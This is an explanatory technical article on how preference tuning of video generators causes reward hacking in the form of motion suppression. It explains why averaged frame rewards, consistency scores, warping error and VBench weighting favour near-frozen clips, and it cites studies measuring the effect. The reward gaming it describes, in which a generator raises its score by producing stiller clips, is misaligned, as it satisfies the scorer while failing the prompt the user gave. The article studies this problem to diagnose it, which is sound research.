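# Motion suppression and reward hacking in preference-tuned video generators

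## How video generators are tuned to preferences

A text-to-video generator is a neural network that produces a short clip from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned video, which is called pretraining. The resulting base model imitates whatever is in the collection, including dull and badly framed footage. Many developers then train the generator further so that human raters prefer its clips in comparisons, or so that its clips score well with a model that imitates those raters. This second stage is called preference tuning.

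Preference tuning usually makes clips cleaner, but it can also reduce their motion, so that a figure who should be running barely moves. This stems partly from how a generator makes a clip and partly from how human choices become a training signal.

### From noise to a clip

Most current generators work on a compressed version of the video. An encoder network shrinks the clip to a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into frames. Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a 13.6-billion-parameter generator whose encoder compresses by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in both height and width, so one position in the latent stands for roughly four frames of an 8-by-8-pixel patch. Compression makes large-scale video generation practical, but Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Video Generation Models*, that it also makes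 fine detail in time harder to reach and motion harder to control precisely in later training.

The generator learns to turn noise into latents. In flow matching, the usual method today, training takes the latent x₀ of a real clip, draws random noise ε of the same size, and blends the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the blend is the clean clip and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The direction from clip to noise is v = ε − x₀, the velocity. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the prompt, and training reduces the squared error of its guess at v. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, gets a velocity from the network, takes a small step towards the clean end, and repeats until t reaches 0. A step from t to a lower value s is

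xₛ = xₜ + (predicted velocity)·(s − t)

Older diffusion models blend clip and noise in other proportions and typically predict the noise, but Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *DanceGRPO* that both sampling rules take the same form after rescaling. In either case, the early, noisy steps settle the broad motion of the clip, as Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) note in *DenseDPO*.

The pretraining loss does not specifically reward movement. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, pretrained generators already tend to produce static scenes and very small movements, because a clip with little motion has fewer chances to go visibly wrong. A still clip from a tuned model is therefore weak evidence that tuning reduced motion, unless it is compared with the base model's output.

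That comparison has a trap in it, which is classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the prompt at random during training, so that one network learned to predict both with a prompt and without. At generation time they combined the two predictions:

guided prediction = (1 + w)·(prediction with prompt) − w·(prediction without prompt)

A larger w pushes the sample further towards whatever the prompt adds, which improves sample quality but reduces variety. Guidance can also raise or lower the amount of motion in a video. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the dynamic degree, the percentage of clips whose measured movement passes a threshold, for two base models. Guidance raised it from 54.17 to 65.28 for the small version of Wan2.1, a text-to-video model,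 and lowered it from 64.63 to 47.97 for SkyReels-I2V, which animates a starting image. One of the tuned versions of Wan2.1 in the same comparison scored 61.11, about seven points above the unguided base model and four below the guided one. A claim that tuning raised or lowered motion is therefore hard to interpret without the base model's guidance setting.

### A model that imitates raters

Raters cannot score the many thousands of clips that a long training run produces. Developers therefore collect a fixed set of comparisons and fit a reward model to them: a network that gives any clip a number, r, meant to predict human judgment. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

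P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices probable by minimizing −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The formula includes which clip a rater chose but not why. If raters tend to pick the calmer of two clips because it has fewer deformed hands, the network can reduce its loss by learning to detect either deformed hands or calmness.

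An image reward, such as HPSv2 or PickScore, scores single frames, and developers apply it to a video by adding up or averaging the frame scores. A video reward scores the whole clip. One of the most widely used is VideoAlign, which some papers call VideoReward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built it in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* by using 12 generators to make 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts and pairing the clips into 182,000 comparisons. Annotators chose the better clip, or called a tie, separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. The same annotators also rated single clips from 1 to 5, but a model fitted to the pairwise choices predicted preferences more accurately than one fitted to the ratings at every dataset size. The final version of VideoAlign extends the Bradley-Terry model with a probability for ties, which keeps the scores of evenly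 matched clips close together.

VideoAlign's network computes visual quality and motion quality from the video alone, before the prompt enters, so that a clip gets the same quality scores under any prompt. This is sensible for sharpness, but it means that a nearly frozen clip gets the same motion score whether the prompt asked for a sleeping cat or a sprinter. Only the text-alignment score can reflect the missing sprint.

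### Three routes into the generator

The usual statement of the goal has two parts: make the average reward high, and subtract a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the base model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the most common example of an anchor, a term that holds the tuned model near the base model or near real data. The best possible solution to this problem has a known form:

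(tuned probability of a clip) ∝ (base probability of the clip) · exp(r / β)

If two clips are equally likely under the base model and the stiller one scores 0.2 higher, the ideal tuned model with β at 0.1 produces the stiller clip about 7.4 times as often. Real training runs do not reach this ideal, but the arithmetic shows why even a slight, consistent bias towards stillness in the scorer can suppress motion.

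Direct preference optimization, or DPO, pursues this goal without a separate reward model. It comes from work on language models, where *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reduced the problem to a simple classification loss on pairs. For video, the developer generates two clips per prompt, has raters choose one, adds noise to both, and checks how well the network predicts the velocity for each. Write e(x) for the squared error of the model in training on clip x, minus the squared error of a frozen copy of the base model on the same clip. The version of the loss that Liu and colleagues derived for flow matching is then

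loss = −log σ( −(β/2) · [ e(preferred) − e(rejected) ] )

The loss falls when the model improves on the preferred clip relative to the rejected one. Every consistent difference between the two clips affects this relative improvement, including how fast things move. The derivation gives a β that falls to zero at the noisy end of the process, where the broad motion takes shape. Liu and colleagues found that this schedule led to visual artifacts and reward hacking, so they kept β constant.

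Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does use a reward model, and uses it on fresh clips throughout training. For each prompt the generator makes a group of clips, the reward model scores them, and each clip i receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then raises the probability of the denoising steps that produced clips with a positive advantage and lowers it for the steps that produced the other clips, with a cap on the size of each update. This requires random sampling, but the flow-matching sampler is deterministic after the initial noise. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) made the sampler random while keeping the same overall distribution at each noise level. Xue and colleagues made a similar change, and started all clips in a group from the same noise because different starting noises led to reward hacking and unstable training on video.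 They also left out the KL penalty by default because they had seen little difference without it.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes small score differences within a group count as much as large ones. Four clips with scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 get the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as four clips with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. When the clips in a group are otherwise about equally good, a tiny scoring edge for the stiller ones therefore becomes a full-strength training signal. Xue and colleagues also apply each clip's single score equally to every denoising step, so the update doesn't reflect which step, or which second of the video, affected the score. Choi and colleagues also generate and score clips, but they weight the ordinary flow-matching loss by the reward, so they don't need the step probabilities.

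The reward gradient route gives much denser feedback. If the reward model is differentiable, calculus shows how the score would change with each pixel, and the chain rule carries this back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the weights θ of the generator:

∇θ R = Σₜ (∂R/∂xₜ) · (∂xₜ/∂θ)

In *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*, Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) found that training a video generator with the scorer's gradient is far more efficient than training it with a single number per clip, and that the advantage grows with the video's resolution. The gradient method needs a lot of memory, which they reduced by sending the gradient through only one denoising step and decoding a random subset of the frames. The method is also risky when the scorer has a flaw, because the gradient pushes the generator directly toward whatever raises the score.

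### A rising score and a dancer who stops dancing

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. *GARDO* (2025) attributes this to the reward model being an imperfect proxy for human preference. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a second problem, which arises during training. The reward model stays frozen while the generator changes, so the clips become less like those the reward model learned from, and its scores become unreliable. DPO on human labels has no reward model to exploit, but the labels are also a proxy for human preference and can also be imperfect.

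Motion suppression is a fall in the amount of movement in generated videos caused by preference tuning, and it is one form of reward hacking. The score rises because the clip has fewer defects, and it has fewer defects partly because less happens in it. (A calmer clip of a mountain lake may of course be a better clip. The trouble begins when the prompt called for the movement that went missing.)

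In an example from Wu and colleagues, the prompt asks for a popping dancer making precise isolation movements in a studio. Popping is a dance style built on sharp, sudden muscle contractions. The base model generates a dancer who moves but has deformed limbs. After ordinary DPO, the limbs are correct but the dancer hardly moves. Any single frame of this second clip would pass for a good photograph of a dancer, but the clip fails as a video of dancing, and that failure would not appear in a list of visible defects.

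### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers have studied the problem in four ways, which support different conclusions. One is to analyse a scoring formula to see what kinds of video can score well. If a metric rewards similarity between neighbouring frames, for example, a frozen clip gets the highest possible score by definition. This analysis cannot show whether any generator will learn to produce frozen clips.

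Researchers can test how motion affects a scorer's ratings by repeating some frames of a finished video, so that it moves less, and scoring both versions. The content is otherwise the same, so a higher score for the altered version must come from the change in timing. However, such clips can be unlike anything a generator would produce.

The choice of pairs strongly affects what human preference labels measure. Raters who compare a clip with a stuttering copy of itself are judging how smoothly it moves. Training data usually contains pairs that differ in more than motion, such as a lively clip with a mangled arm and a calm clip without that defect, so raters have to weigh motion against visual errors.

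Only training runs show what a generator learns, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret because the base model, tuning method, prompts and guidance setting can all affect the outcome. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tuned two video-editing systems by reward gradient against the same composite score. In their tests, this score favoured clips with repeated frames. Movement fell by 61 percent in one system and rose by 19 percent in the other, which they tested on only eight source videos.

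## How motion is measured and what the measures miss

Any finding that tuning reduced motion depends on how the researchers measured it. Most studies of preference-tuned generators use *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark that divides video generation into 16 dimensions, each with around 100 prompts and its own automatic score. Five of the dimensions concern change over time: subject consistency, background consistency, temporal flickering, motion smoothness and dynamic degree. Only dynamic degree rises when a clip contains more motion.

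### Four scores that favour a frozen clip

Subject consistency tests whether a cow at the start of a clip is still the same cow at the end. A vision network called DINO turns frame t into a list of numbers, dₜ, that describes its content. With each list scaled to length 1, the product of two lists measures how similar the frames are, and identical frames give exactly 1. For a clip of T frames the score is

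subject consistency = average over t = 2 … T of ½·(d₁·dₜ + dₜ₋₁·dₜ)

so VBench compares every frame with the first frame and with the one just before it. Background consistency uses the same formula with features from another network, CLIP. A frozen clip gets a perfect score on both. A dancer who spins round will usually lose some points on the first, even if her face and clothes stay the same throughout, because her back looks different from her front.

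The temporal flickering score is calculated from the average absolute difference in pixel values between neighbouring frames. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the score is 255 minus that difference, divided by 255. An average change of 5 levels gives 0.980, whether the change comes from a shimmering wall or a passing car. Huang and colleagues therefore scored only still scenes. They wrote prompts for such scenes and used optical flow to discard any clip with visible movement. To check that the restriction was harmless, they had people judge flicker on three sets of prompts with different amounts of movement. The results for the four generators correlated at about 99 percent between sets.

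That is good evidence about how four generators from 2023 ranked, but weaker evidence about a tuned generator whose flicker appears mainly around moving hands, because the score would leave those clips out. *Frozen by the Mean* (2026) also notes in its own VBench results that the filter can keep different numbers of clips for different methods.

VBench measures motion smoothness by deleting every second frame, reconstructing the missing frames from their neighbours with an interpolation network, and measuring how far the reconstructions are from the originals. The reasoning is that real objects follow simple paths over a few frames, so smooth motion is easy to fill in. But a still clip is even easier to fill in, so it scores well despite having no motion. Abrupt movements, such as a popping dancer's, are hard to fill in and can score poorly even when the generator gets them right.

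*FVMD* (2024) describes tests with intensely moving reference videos, in which VBench penalized good and bad generated videos alike for flicker and lack of smoothness, and gave both high scores for dynamic degree. Scores for current systems also differ too little to separate the systems well. *WorldJen* (2026) reports that modern generators score about 0.97 to 0.99 on motion smoothness and both consistency measures.

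A smoothness average can also miss uneven motion. Many generators store four frames in one position of the latent, and the decoder sometimes puts most of the movement into one or two of the four. VBench has no score for this stutter, but *HorizonFlow* (2026) measures it by dividing each frame into blocks and tracking how much each block changes from one frame to the next. When these changes are plotted, even motion gives a flat line, while stutter gives a sawtooth that repeats every four frames.

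### What counts as a dynamic clip

Huang and colleagues added dynamic degree because they had seen some models produce static videos even for prompts that described movement, and gain an unfair advantage on the other temporal scores. The measure relies on RAFT, a network that estimates optical flow, meaning how far each pixel's content moves between two frames. *Edited Endpoints as Partial Goals for Image-to-Video Generation* (2026) sets out the exact rule:

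1. Sample the clip at 8 frames per second, which gives N frames.
2. Estimate the flow for each pair of neighbouring frames and average the largest 5 percent of the values.
3. Pass the pair if this average exceeds 6 × min(H, W) / 256 pixels, where H and W are the height and width of the frame.
4. Call the clip dynamic if at least 4N/16 pairs pass, rounded to a whole number.

The dynamic degree of a generator is the percentage of its clips that qualify.

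For a clip of 480 × 832 pixels, the threshold is 6 × 480 / 256 = 11.25 pixels per pair of frames. The frames in each pair are an eighth of a second apart, so the threshold is a moderate speed of 90 pixels per second, enough to cross the height of the frame in a little over five seconds. A five-second clip has 41 sampled frames, which make 40 pairs, and 10 of the pairs must pass, so something has to move at least this fast for about a quarter of the clip.

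The 5 percent rule allows for small moving objects, but it can miss those that fill less than 5 percent of the frame. Here that is about 20,000 pixels, or a square of roughly 141 by 141. Suppose a bird fills 1 percent of the frame and flies 40 pixels per pair across a motionless sky. The average over the fastest 5 percent is then 8 pixels, and the clip counts as static. If the bird flies 60 pixels per pair, the average is 12 and the clip counts as dynamic.

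The yes-or-no verdict discards how much each clip moves. Dynamic degree would stay at 100 if tuning slowed every clip from 60 pixels per pair to 12, but it would drop from 100 to 0 if tuning slowed every clip from 12 to 11. A fall of 20 points therefore means that a net fifth of the clips went from passing to failing, not that movement fell by a fifth.

A continuous score avoids this. *Frequency-Step Cache* (2026), which calls the VBench verdict coarse, divides the average of the fastest 5 percent by the threshold and uses the ratio. *WorldArena* (2026) passes nearly the same ratio through a smooth curve:

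score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·(v/τ − 1)))

Here v is the average flow of the fastest 5 percent, τ is VBench's threshold and α sets the steepness. A clip at the threshold scores 0.5, and one just below it scores slightly less instead of zero.

Small samples make the percentage noisier still. *Frozen by the Mean* generated one video per prompt, which left 72 videos per method for dynamic degree, so each clip changes the score by 1.4 points. If a generator's true rate is 50 percent, the measured rate will fall within about 11 points of it 95 percent of the time. Running both methods on the same prompts helps. *Frozen by the Mean* does this and reports an interval for the difference, calculated by resampling the prompts 2,000 times. The seven-point gap that Choi and colleagues found between a tuned version of Wan2.1 and its unguided base model would be five clips in a set of 72.

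The choice of prompts affects dynamic degree even more. Huang and colleagues measured VideoCrafter's dynamic degree at 89.72 on the prompts for subject consistency, which describe things that move, at 51.63 on the prompts for background consistency, and at 0 on the prompts for still scenes. Dynamic degrees from different papers can be compared only if the papers used the same prompts.

### Camera pans, shaking, flicker and cuts

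Optical flow measures change in the picture, whether a runner or something else causes it. If the camera pans across a motionless street at 12 pixels per frame pair, the clip passes even though nothing in the street moves. *Edited Endpoints* states that dynamic degree includes camera motion. A shaking picture also passes. If the frames jump 12 pixels left and then 12 pixels right, each pair clears the threshold even though there is no net movement.

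Flicker can have a similar effect. RAFT estimates where the content of each patch went, and when texture or brightness changes in place, the best match may be elsewhere in the frame. The estimated flow then rises because of a defect, even though nothing moved. These errors do more damage when developers use optical flow as a training reward, since the generator can then learn to raise the reward with whichever kind of change is easiest to produce.

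A scene cut can make the estimated flow enormous, because RAFT has no correct match between the two scenes. But the cut affects only one pair of frames, and a five-second clip needs ten passing pairs to count as dynamic. One cut therefore cannot make a still clip dynamic, though it can tip a clip that already has nine passing pairs. It will also inflate any measure that averages flow over the whole clip.

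Several papers try to separate these causes:

- **Camera movement.** *Golden Anchor for Video Generation* (2026) subtracts the median flow of the frame and measures what is left. This removes a simple pan, but the paper warns that the median need not isolate camera motion. If a walking figure fills most of the frame, for instance, the median follows the figure. In a zoom, the picture spreads outwards in all directions, so the median can be close to zero and the camera's movement remains in the result.
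- **Cuts and reversals.** *Edited Endpoints* detects cuts by comparing the least similar pair of neighbouring frames with the typical pair. It also checks whether the background moves back in the second half of a clip along the direction it took in the first.
- **Sensible movement.** *AnimationBench* (2026), a benchmark for cartoons, gives separate scores for dynamic degree, for whether motion makes sense, and for camera-motion consistency. Wan2.2 and Veo3.1 have almost the same dynamic degree there, 76.67 and 75.00, but their camera scores are 42.86 and 80.36.

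Even perfectly separating camera motion from subject motion would not show whether the subject moves believably. *Enhancing Autoregressive Video Generation via Representation Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cautions that dynamic degree measures detected movement, whether or not it is plausible, and that consistency scores can rise simply because movement falls. It therefore interprets both measures alongside image quality and the videos themselves.

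### How little stillness costs in the total

Many papers lead with VBench's total score, in which a large loss of motion can be almost invisible. The weights are public, in the code of the VBench leaderboard on Hugging Face. The script first rescales each score between a fixed minimum and maximum. It then takes a weighted average of seven dimensions as the quality score, in which dynamic degree has a weight of 0.5 and the other six have a weight of 1. The nine dimensions that concern the prompt's content and style form the semantic score. The total is

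total = (4 × quality + semantic) / 5

Dynamic degree has a weight of 0.5 in the quality score, where the weights add up to 6.5, so a 50-point drop in it lowers quality by 50 × 0.5 / 6.5 = 3.85 points. The total score falls by four fifths of that, or 3.08 points.

The rescaling adds to the imbalance in the weights. Motion smoothness, for example, runs from 0.706 to 0.9975, so one point of raw smoothness becomes 3.4 points after rescaling. Dynamic degree already runs from 0 to 1, so rescaling doesn't change it.

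| Dimension | Range used for rescaling | Weight | Effect of one raw point on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 0.1462–1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Background consistency | 0.2615–1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Temporal flickering | 0.6293–1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Motion smoothness | 0.706–0.9975 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0–1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Imaging quality | 0–1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Dynamic degree | 0–1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

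One extra point of motion smoothness therefore makes up for a loss of almost seven points in dynamic degree. If a generator scored 97 on each of the four measures that favour stillness, and tuning pushed all four to the top of their ranges, the total would gain 3.09 points, just enough to offset a 50-point fall in dynamic degree. That gain is an upper limit, and the 1.00 point of it that comes from flicker is doubtful because VBench scores flicker on still scenes anyway. But any improvement in sharpness or in following the prompt would raise the total further. In the velocity-matching comparison by Choi and colleagues, the total rose as motion vanished.

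The quality score is insensitive to other serious failures. *DisCa* (2026) compares ways of speeding up a generator. One method produced completely blurred or collapsed output in an example, but its quality score was only 6.3 percent below that of the unaccelerated model. *DisCa* therefore uses the semantic score as its main measure. That may be sensible for blur, but none of the semantic score's dimensions measures the amount of movement.

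### When a lower score may mean better motion

A fall in dynamic degree is not always a loss. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Salt*, trained video generators to work in very few denoising steps. This is a form of distillation, in which a fast model learns from a slow one, so their results say nothing directly about preference tuning. They do raise the question of how to read the scores. On 30-second videos from a generator called Causal Forcing, their training had these effects:

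| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 76.95 | 54.02 |
| Subject consistency | 96.29 | 97.16 |
| Temporal flickering | 95.47 | 96.95 |
| Motion smoothness | 97.67 | 98.32 |
| Quality score | 82.57 | 82.15 |
| Semantic score | 60.25 | 62.77 |
| Total score | 78.11 | 78.28 |

Under the leaderboard's weights, the 23-point fall in dynamic degree lowers the quality score by 1.76 points. Small rises in the scores for subject consistency, flickering and smoothness add back 1.11 points. The quality score ends only 0.42 lower, and a higher semantic score raises the total above its starting value.

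Ge and colleagues argue that the motion improved. Flicker, abrupt scene changes and noisy transitions add optical flow, so removing them lowers dynamic degree. In their example, the original generator suddenly turns a girl who is reading into a different person. Flow in that clip averaged 18.66, with a single peak of 209 at the switch. Their version kept the same girl throughout and averaged 11.50. They also cite the generator's VideoAlign motion-quality score, which rose from 1.43 to 2.20.

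The general point is right, since the clip with more flow was clearly the worse one, but it is much less certain that this explains the fall of 23 points. A single switch inflates average flow, but VBench counts the frame pairs that pass a threshold, so an extreme pair counts no more than one that barely passes. The clips that stopped qualifying must therefore have lost movement, or something resembling it, across many pairs. A reduction in persistent flicker could explain that loss, and so could calmer subjects. Either change would also raise the other VBench scores, so those rises don't show which one occurred.

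VideoAlign's scores are not decisive either, because they come from five-second clips, while the drop in dynamic degree comes from 30-second clips. Its motion score is also computed without the prompt.

Two other results in *Salt* suggest that the method can produce smooth video without suppressing motion. On a second generator, LongLive, dynamic degree hardly changed (63.45 to 63.68), while the flickering and smoothness scores improved slightly. When Ge and colleagues added an adversarial term to their image-to-video training, dynamic degree rose from 52.85 to 68.13 and smoothness barely changed (98.37 to 98.30), though the flickering score dropped by about one point.

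### Judging movement against the prompt

All of these measures ignore what the user asked for. *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) argued that generators could get inflated scores on existing quality metrics by producing clips in which little happened, and it introduced a test protocol called DEVIL to address this. DEVIL grades prompts by how much movement they call for and measures movement at several time scales, from neighbouring frames to the whole video. It reports how wide a range of movement a generator can produce, how well the amount follows the prompt, and how good the videos are once their movement is taken into account. The results correlated more than 90 percent with human ratings.

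Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *V.I.P*, made a simpler change to VBench. They shrank video generators by removing parts of the network, then restored quality with a form of DPO that treated the full model's clips as preferred. They noticed that many of VBench's dynamic-degree prompts describe scenes that should be still. So they rated each prompt on a three-step scale, from no movement to considerable movement, and counted only prompts at the top step as requests for motion. Their revised score credits moving clips on those prompts and still clips on the rest.

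Experiments by Kim and colleagues also show why it is risky to aim for more measured motion. Removing parts of the generator AnimateDiff in stages raised its dynamic degree on VideoScore, a scorer trained on human ratings, from 2.684 to 2.736 by the last stage, while temporal consistency fell from 2.505 to 2.469. In some cases the apparent motion from a damaged network raised its total score, so they had to add a separate consistency check when choosing which parts to remove.

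The revised score is a clear improvement, but adding its two halves together can hide a loss of motion. For example, a test might have 50 prompts for movement and 22 for stillness. Before tuning, the generator produces movement on 40 of the 50 and stillness on 7 of the 22. After tuning, it produces movement on 30 of the 50 and stillness on 17 of the 22. The score is 47 out of 72 both times, although ten fewer clips move when they should, so the two halves need to be reported separately. The middle step of the scale is also awkward, because a frozen picture earns full credit on a prompt for slight movement, such as a woman breathing in her sleep.

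Splitting the prompts at least gives a workable test of whether a fall in motion is harmful. It is harmful if the prompt asked for the lost movement, or if viewers comparing the clips miss it. The dancer who stops dancing is a case of the first kind. A prompt for "a woman in a café" asks for no particular movement, so the viewers have to decide, and some will prefer the calmer clip.

In VBench's human validation, Huang and colleagues told annotators to consider only the dimension being tested. Agreement on dynamic degree therefore means that people's judgments of which clips have more movement match RAFT's motion estimates, but it doesn't show which clips people would rather watch. The deciding evidence on the 23-point fall in *Salt* would be the dynamic degree on prompts that ask for action, together with a comparison in which viewers see both versions and know the prompt.

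## Why a still clip can earn a high score

A frozen clip gets a perfect score on four of VBench's measures. Many of the scores that developers use for tuning have a similar weakness, which simple algebra can show without any generated video. The method is to find the clips that maximize each score, because tuning pushes the generator towards them.

### Averaging over frames

Let r(xₜ, c) be the score that an image reward gives frame xₜ under the prompt c. The clip's score is then the average over its T frames:

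R = average over t = 1 … T of r(xₜ, c)

If x* is the best-scoring frame in a clip, every frame scores at most r(x*, c), so the clip's average is also at most r(x*, c). A clip that shows x* from start to finish has an average of r(x*, c). Repeating the best frame therefore never lowers the score, and it raises the score whenever some other frame is worse. For example, if four frames score 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, the clip averages 0.70, and repeating the third frame throughout gives 0.90.

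Whether freezing a clip raises its score depends on which frame is frozen. As Li and colleagues point out in their work on video editing, repeating the first frame reproduces that frame's score, which need not equal the original average. Here it would give 0.60, lower than the moving clip's score. Freezing a random frame would give 0.70 on average, the same as the moving clip. A frame average therefore rewards holding a good frame rather than stillness itself, and the gain is the gap between the best frame's score and the average. That gap is probably widest in clips full of action, where limbs blur and faces turn away from the camera.

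The generator can also get part of the gain without freezing the whole clip. If the clip holds its best frame for longer, so that the frame scores are 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the average rises to 0.775.

Giving some frames more weight than others doesn't remove the problem. In *InstructVideo*, an early attempt to tune a video generator to human preferences, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) scored four random frames from each 16-frame clip with HPSv2. They multiplied each score by a weight that falls from 1 at the centre of the clip to about 0.02 four frames away. The weights depend only on a frame's position, so putting x* in every position still gives the highest total that the clip's frames allow.

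Scoring fewer frames leaves even more of the clip unchecked. *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) averages HPSv3 over five frames, one per second of video at 16 frames per second, so about fifteen of every sixteen frames don't affect the score. Huang and colleagues compute VBench's aesthetic and imaging quality scores from every frame, but as plain averages, so the proof applies to these scores too.

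### Shuffled and flickering clips

Shuffling a clip's frames doesn't change the average of their scores. A clip of a dive therefore scores the same when played backwards, with the diver rising feet first out of the water. The frames don't have to form a continuous movement either. If two very different frames each score 0.9, a clip that alternates rapidly between them scores the same as a smooth clip whose frames all score 0.9.

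*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,000 generated clips with plenty of motion. Each clip was cut into six segments, which were reordered so that none stayed in place. PickScore, which scores frames independently, scored the original higher in 45.0 percent of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Exact ties were rare, perhaps because a scorer that samples only some frames gets a different sample after the shuffle. Human raters chose the original every time. Video reward models receive the frames in order and could use that information, but VideoAlign, the best of nine reward models on this test, scored the original higher in only 60.8 percent of pairs.

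Scores for temporal consistency penalize shuffling and flicker because they compare neighbouring frames. Suppose four frames A, B, C and D from a smooth movement each have a frame score of 0.90, and similarity falls by 0.05 for every step between two frames. A and B then have a similarity of 0.95, and A and D have a similarity of 0.85.

| Clip | Frame average | Average similarity of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
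| Smooth: A B C D | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled: B D A C | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Flickering: A D A D | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Frozen: A A A A | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The frame average penalises neither stillness nor flicker. The consistency score penalises flicker, but it is higher for the frozen clip than for the smooth one. It also rises with every reduction in speed, so halving the speed of the smooth clip would raise its similarity from 0.95 to 0.975.

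Adding the scores together doesn't cancel these faults, because the frozen clip has the highest value in both columns, or ties for it, and so comes first under any sum with positive weights. If a developer adds a consistency term to stop flicker, a score that didn't penalise stillness will now reward it.

### Similarity and warping error

The numbers in the table are invented, except for the frozen clip's perfect similarity. Identical frames score exactly 1, the maximum, as they do on VBench's consistency scores. A moving clip can tie with a frozen one only if the network gives the same description to frames that differ. On scores based on pixel differences, a moving clip can't tie, because the difference is zero only if every pixel stays the same.

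Warping error is fairer, since it tries to allow for movement. As *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (2025) explains, it uses optical flow to move the pixels of one frame to where they should be in the next, then measures how far this prediction is from the actual frame. *Blind Video Temporal Consistency via Deep Video Prior* (2020) gives the error for a frame Oₜ and an earlier frame Oₛ as

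E(Oₜ, Oₛ) = [ Σᵢ Mᵢ · |Oₜ(i) − W(Oₛ)(i)| ] / Σᵢ Mᵢ

Here W(Oₛ) is the earlier frame after warping, i runs over the pixels, and M leaves out pixels that are hidden in one of the frames. If a ball moves ten pixels and the flow estimate is right, warping carries the ball to its new position and the error there is zero.

In a frozen clip the true flow is zero everywhere, so warping leaves the frame as it was. Every difference is then zero, and the error cannot go lower. (Estimated flow comes close to this ideal: Li and colleagues measured an error of 0.03 on frozen clips, against 33.20 on the originals.)

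A perfect moving clip would tie with a still one on warping error, but real footage contains shadows, reflections and blur that optical flow cannot account for. *Learning Motion-Appearance Coupling Priors for Solving Video Inverse Problems* (2026) reports a warping error of 0.00063, on its own scale, for the real videos in a test set. Several methods for sharpening low-resolution video had lower errors. The paper warns that such low values may come from smoothing over time, and it doesn't use them to rank the methods. A generator could likewise get a lower warping error than real footage by producing less motion.

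*Decoding Without a Decoder* uses the mask M to leave out hidden pixels and the edges of moving objects wherever the forward and backward flow disagree. This keeps bad flow estimates from counting against the generator, but it may also exclude from the average a hand that melts as it moves.

*StreamingT2V* (2024) introduced a motion-aware warp error, which is low only when a clip has both a low warping error and a lot of optical flow. A frozen clip therefore scores badly, but the metric now depends on optical flow, which also rises when the camera shakes.

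A still clip can also earn a high score on measures of motion quality. The reward in *Stream4D* (Ban, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a smoothness factor, which falls when velocities change abruptly from frame to frame, and a rigidity factor, which falls when neighbouring points move at different velocities. Both have the form exp(−roughness). In a frozen clip every velocity is zero, so the roughness is zero and both factors equal 1, their maximum. *Stream4D* therefore multiplies them by a separate term for the amount of motion.

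### One rigid scene

Some developers want the generated world to stay consistent in three dimensions, so that a cupboard keeps its shape as the camera moves past it. One way to score this is to estimate the camera's position for every frame, merge the frames into a single 3D model, render that model from each position, and compare the rendered images with the original frames. A small error means one rigid scene can explain the whole clip.

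If the camera is stationary, the model renders the same picture at every moment, so each pixel has only one brightness for the entire clip. The squared error is smallest when that brightness is the pixel's average over time, and the remaining error is the pixel's variance. Suppose a wall has a brightness of 0.8, and a man in a dark coat, with a brightness of 0.2, covers one pixel of it in one frame out of four. The average is 0.65 and the remaining error at that pixel is 0.0675, however realistically the man walks. The error is zero only if nothing in the picture changes.

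A moving camera lets the picture change, but only in ways that camera movement can produce. *WorldAlign* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking subject, which appears in the merged model at each of its successive positions. Rendering the model back into a frame puts some of these copies on top of the background, so the error rises even where the background is sound. Ban and colleagues conclude that such a reward is highest when the objects freeze and only the camera moves. In practice, generators tuned with such rewards have lost motion.

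A score based on optical flow can rest on the same assumption. *GeoFlow* (2026) calculates the flow that camera movement alone would cause in a static scene and compares it with the flow in the clip. Moving objects necessarily differ from the calculated flow, so *GeoFlow* reduces their influence. He et al. argue that a wall that slides or warps by mistake also looks like a moving object, so this adjustment partly reduces the penalty for a fault the score should detect.

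He and colleagues track the subject with a segmentation network and leave it out of both the 3D model and the comparison. The subject's walking then doesn't raise the error, but a stationary camera still lowers it, because inconsistencies in the geometry hardly show without a change of viewpoint. They therefore add a penalty for too little camera motion. *GeoT2V-Bench* (2026) makes a similar point about evaluation: a nearly static clip may be easy to reconstruct and still fail a prompt that asks the camera to move.

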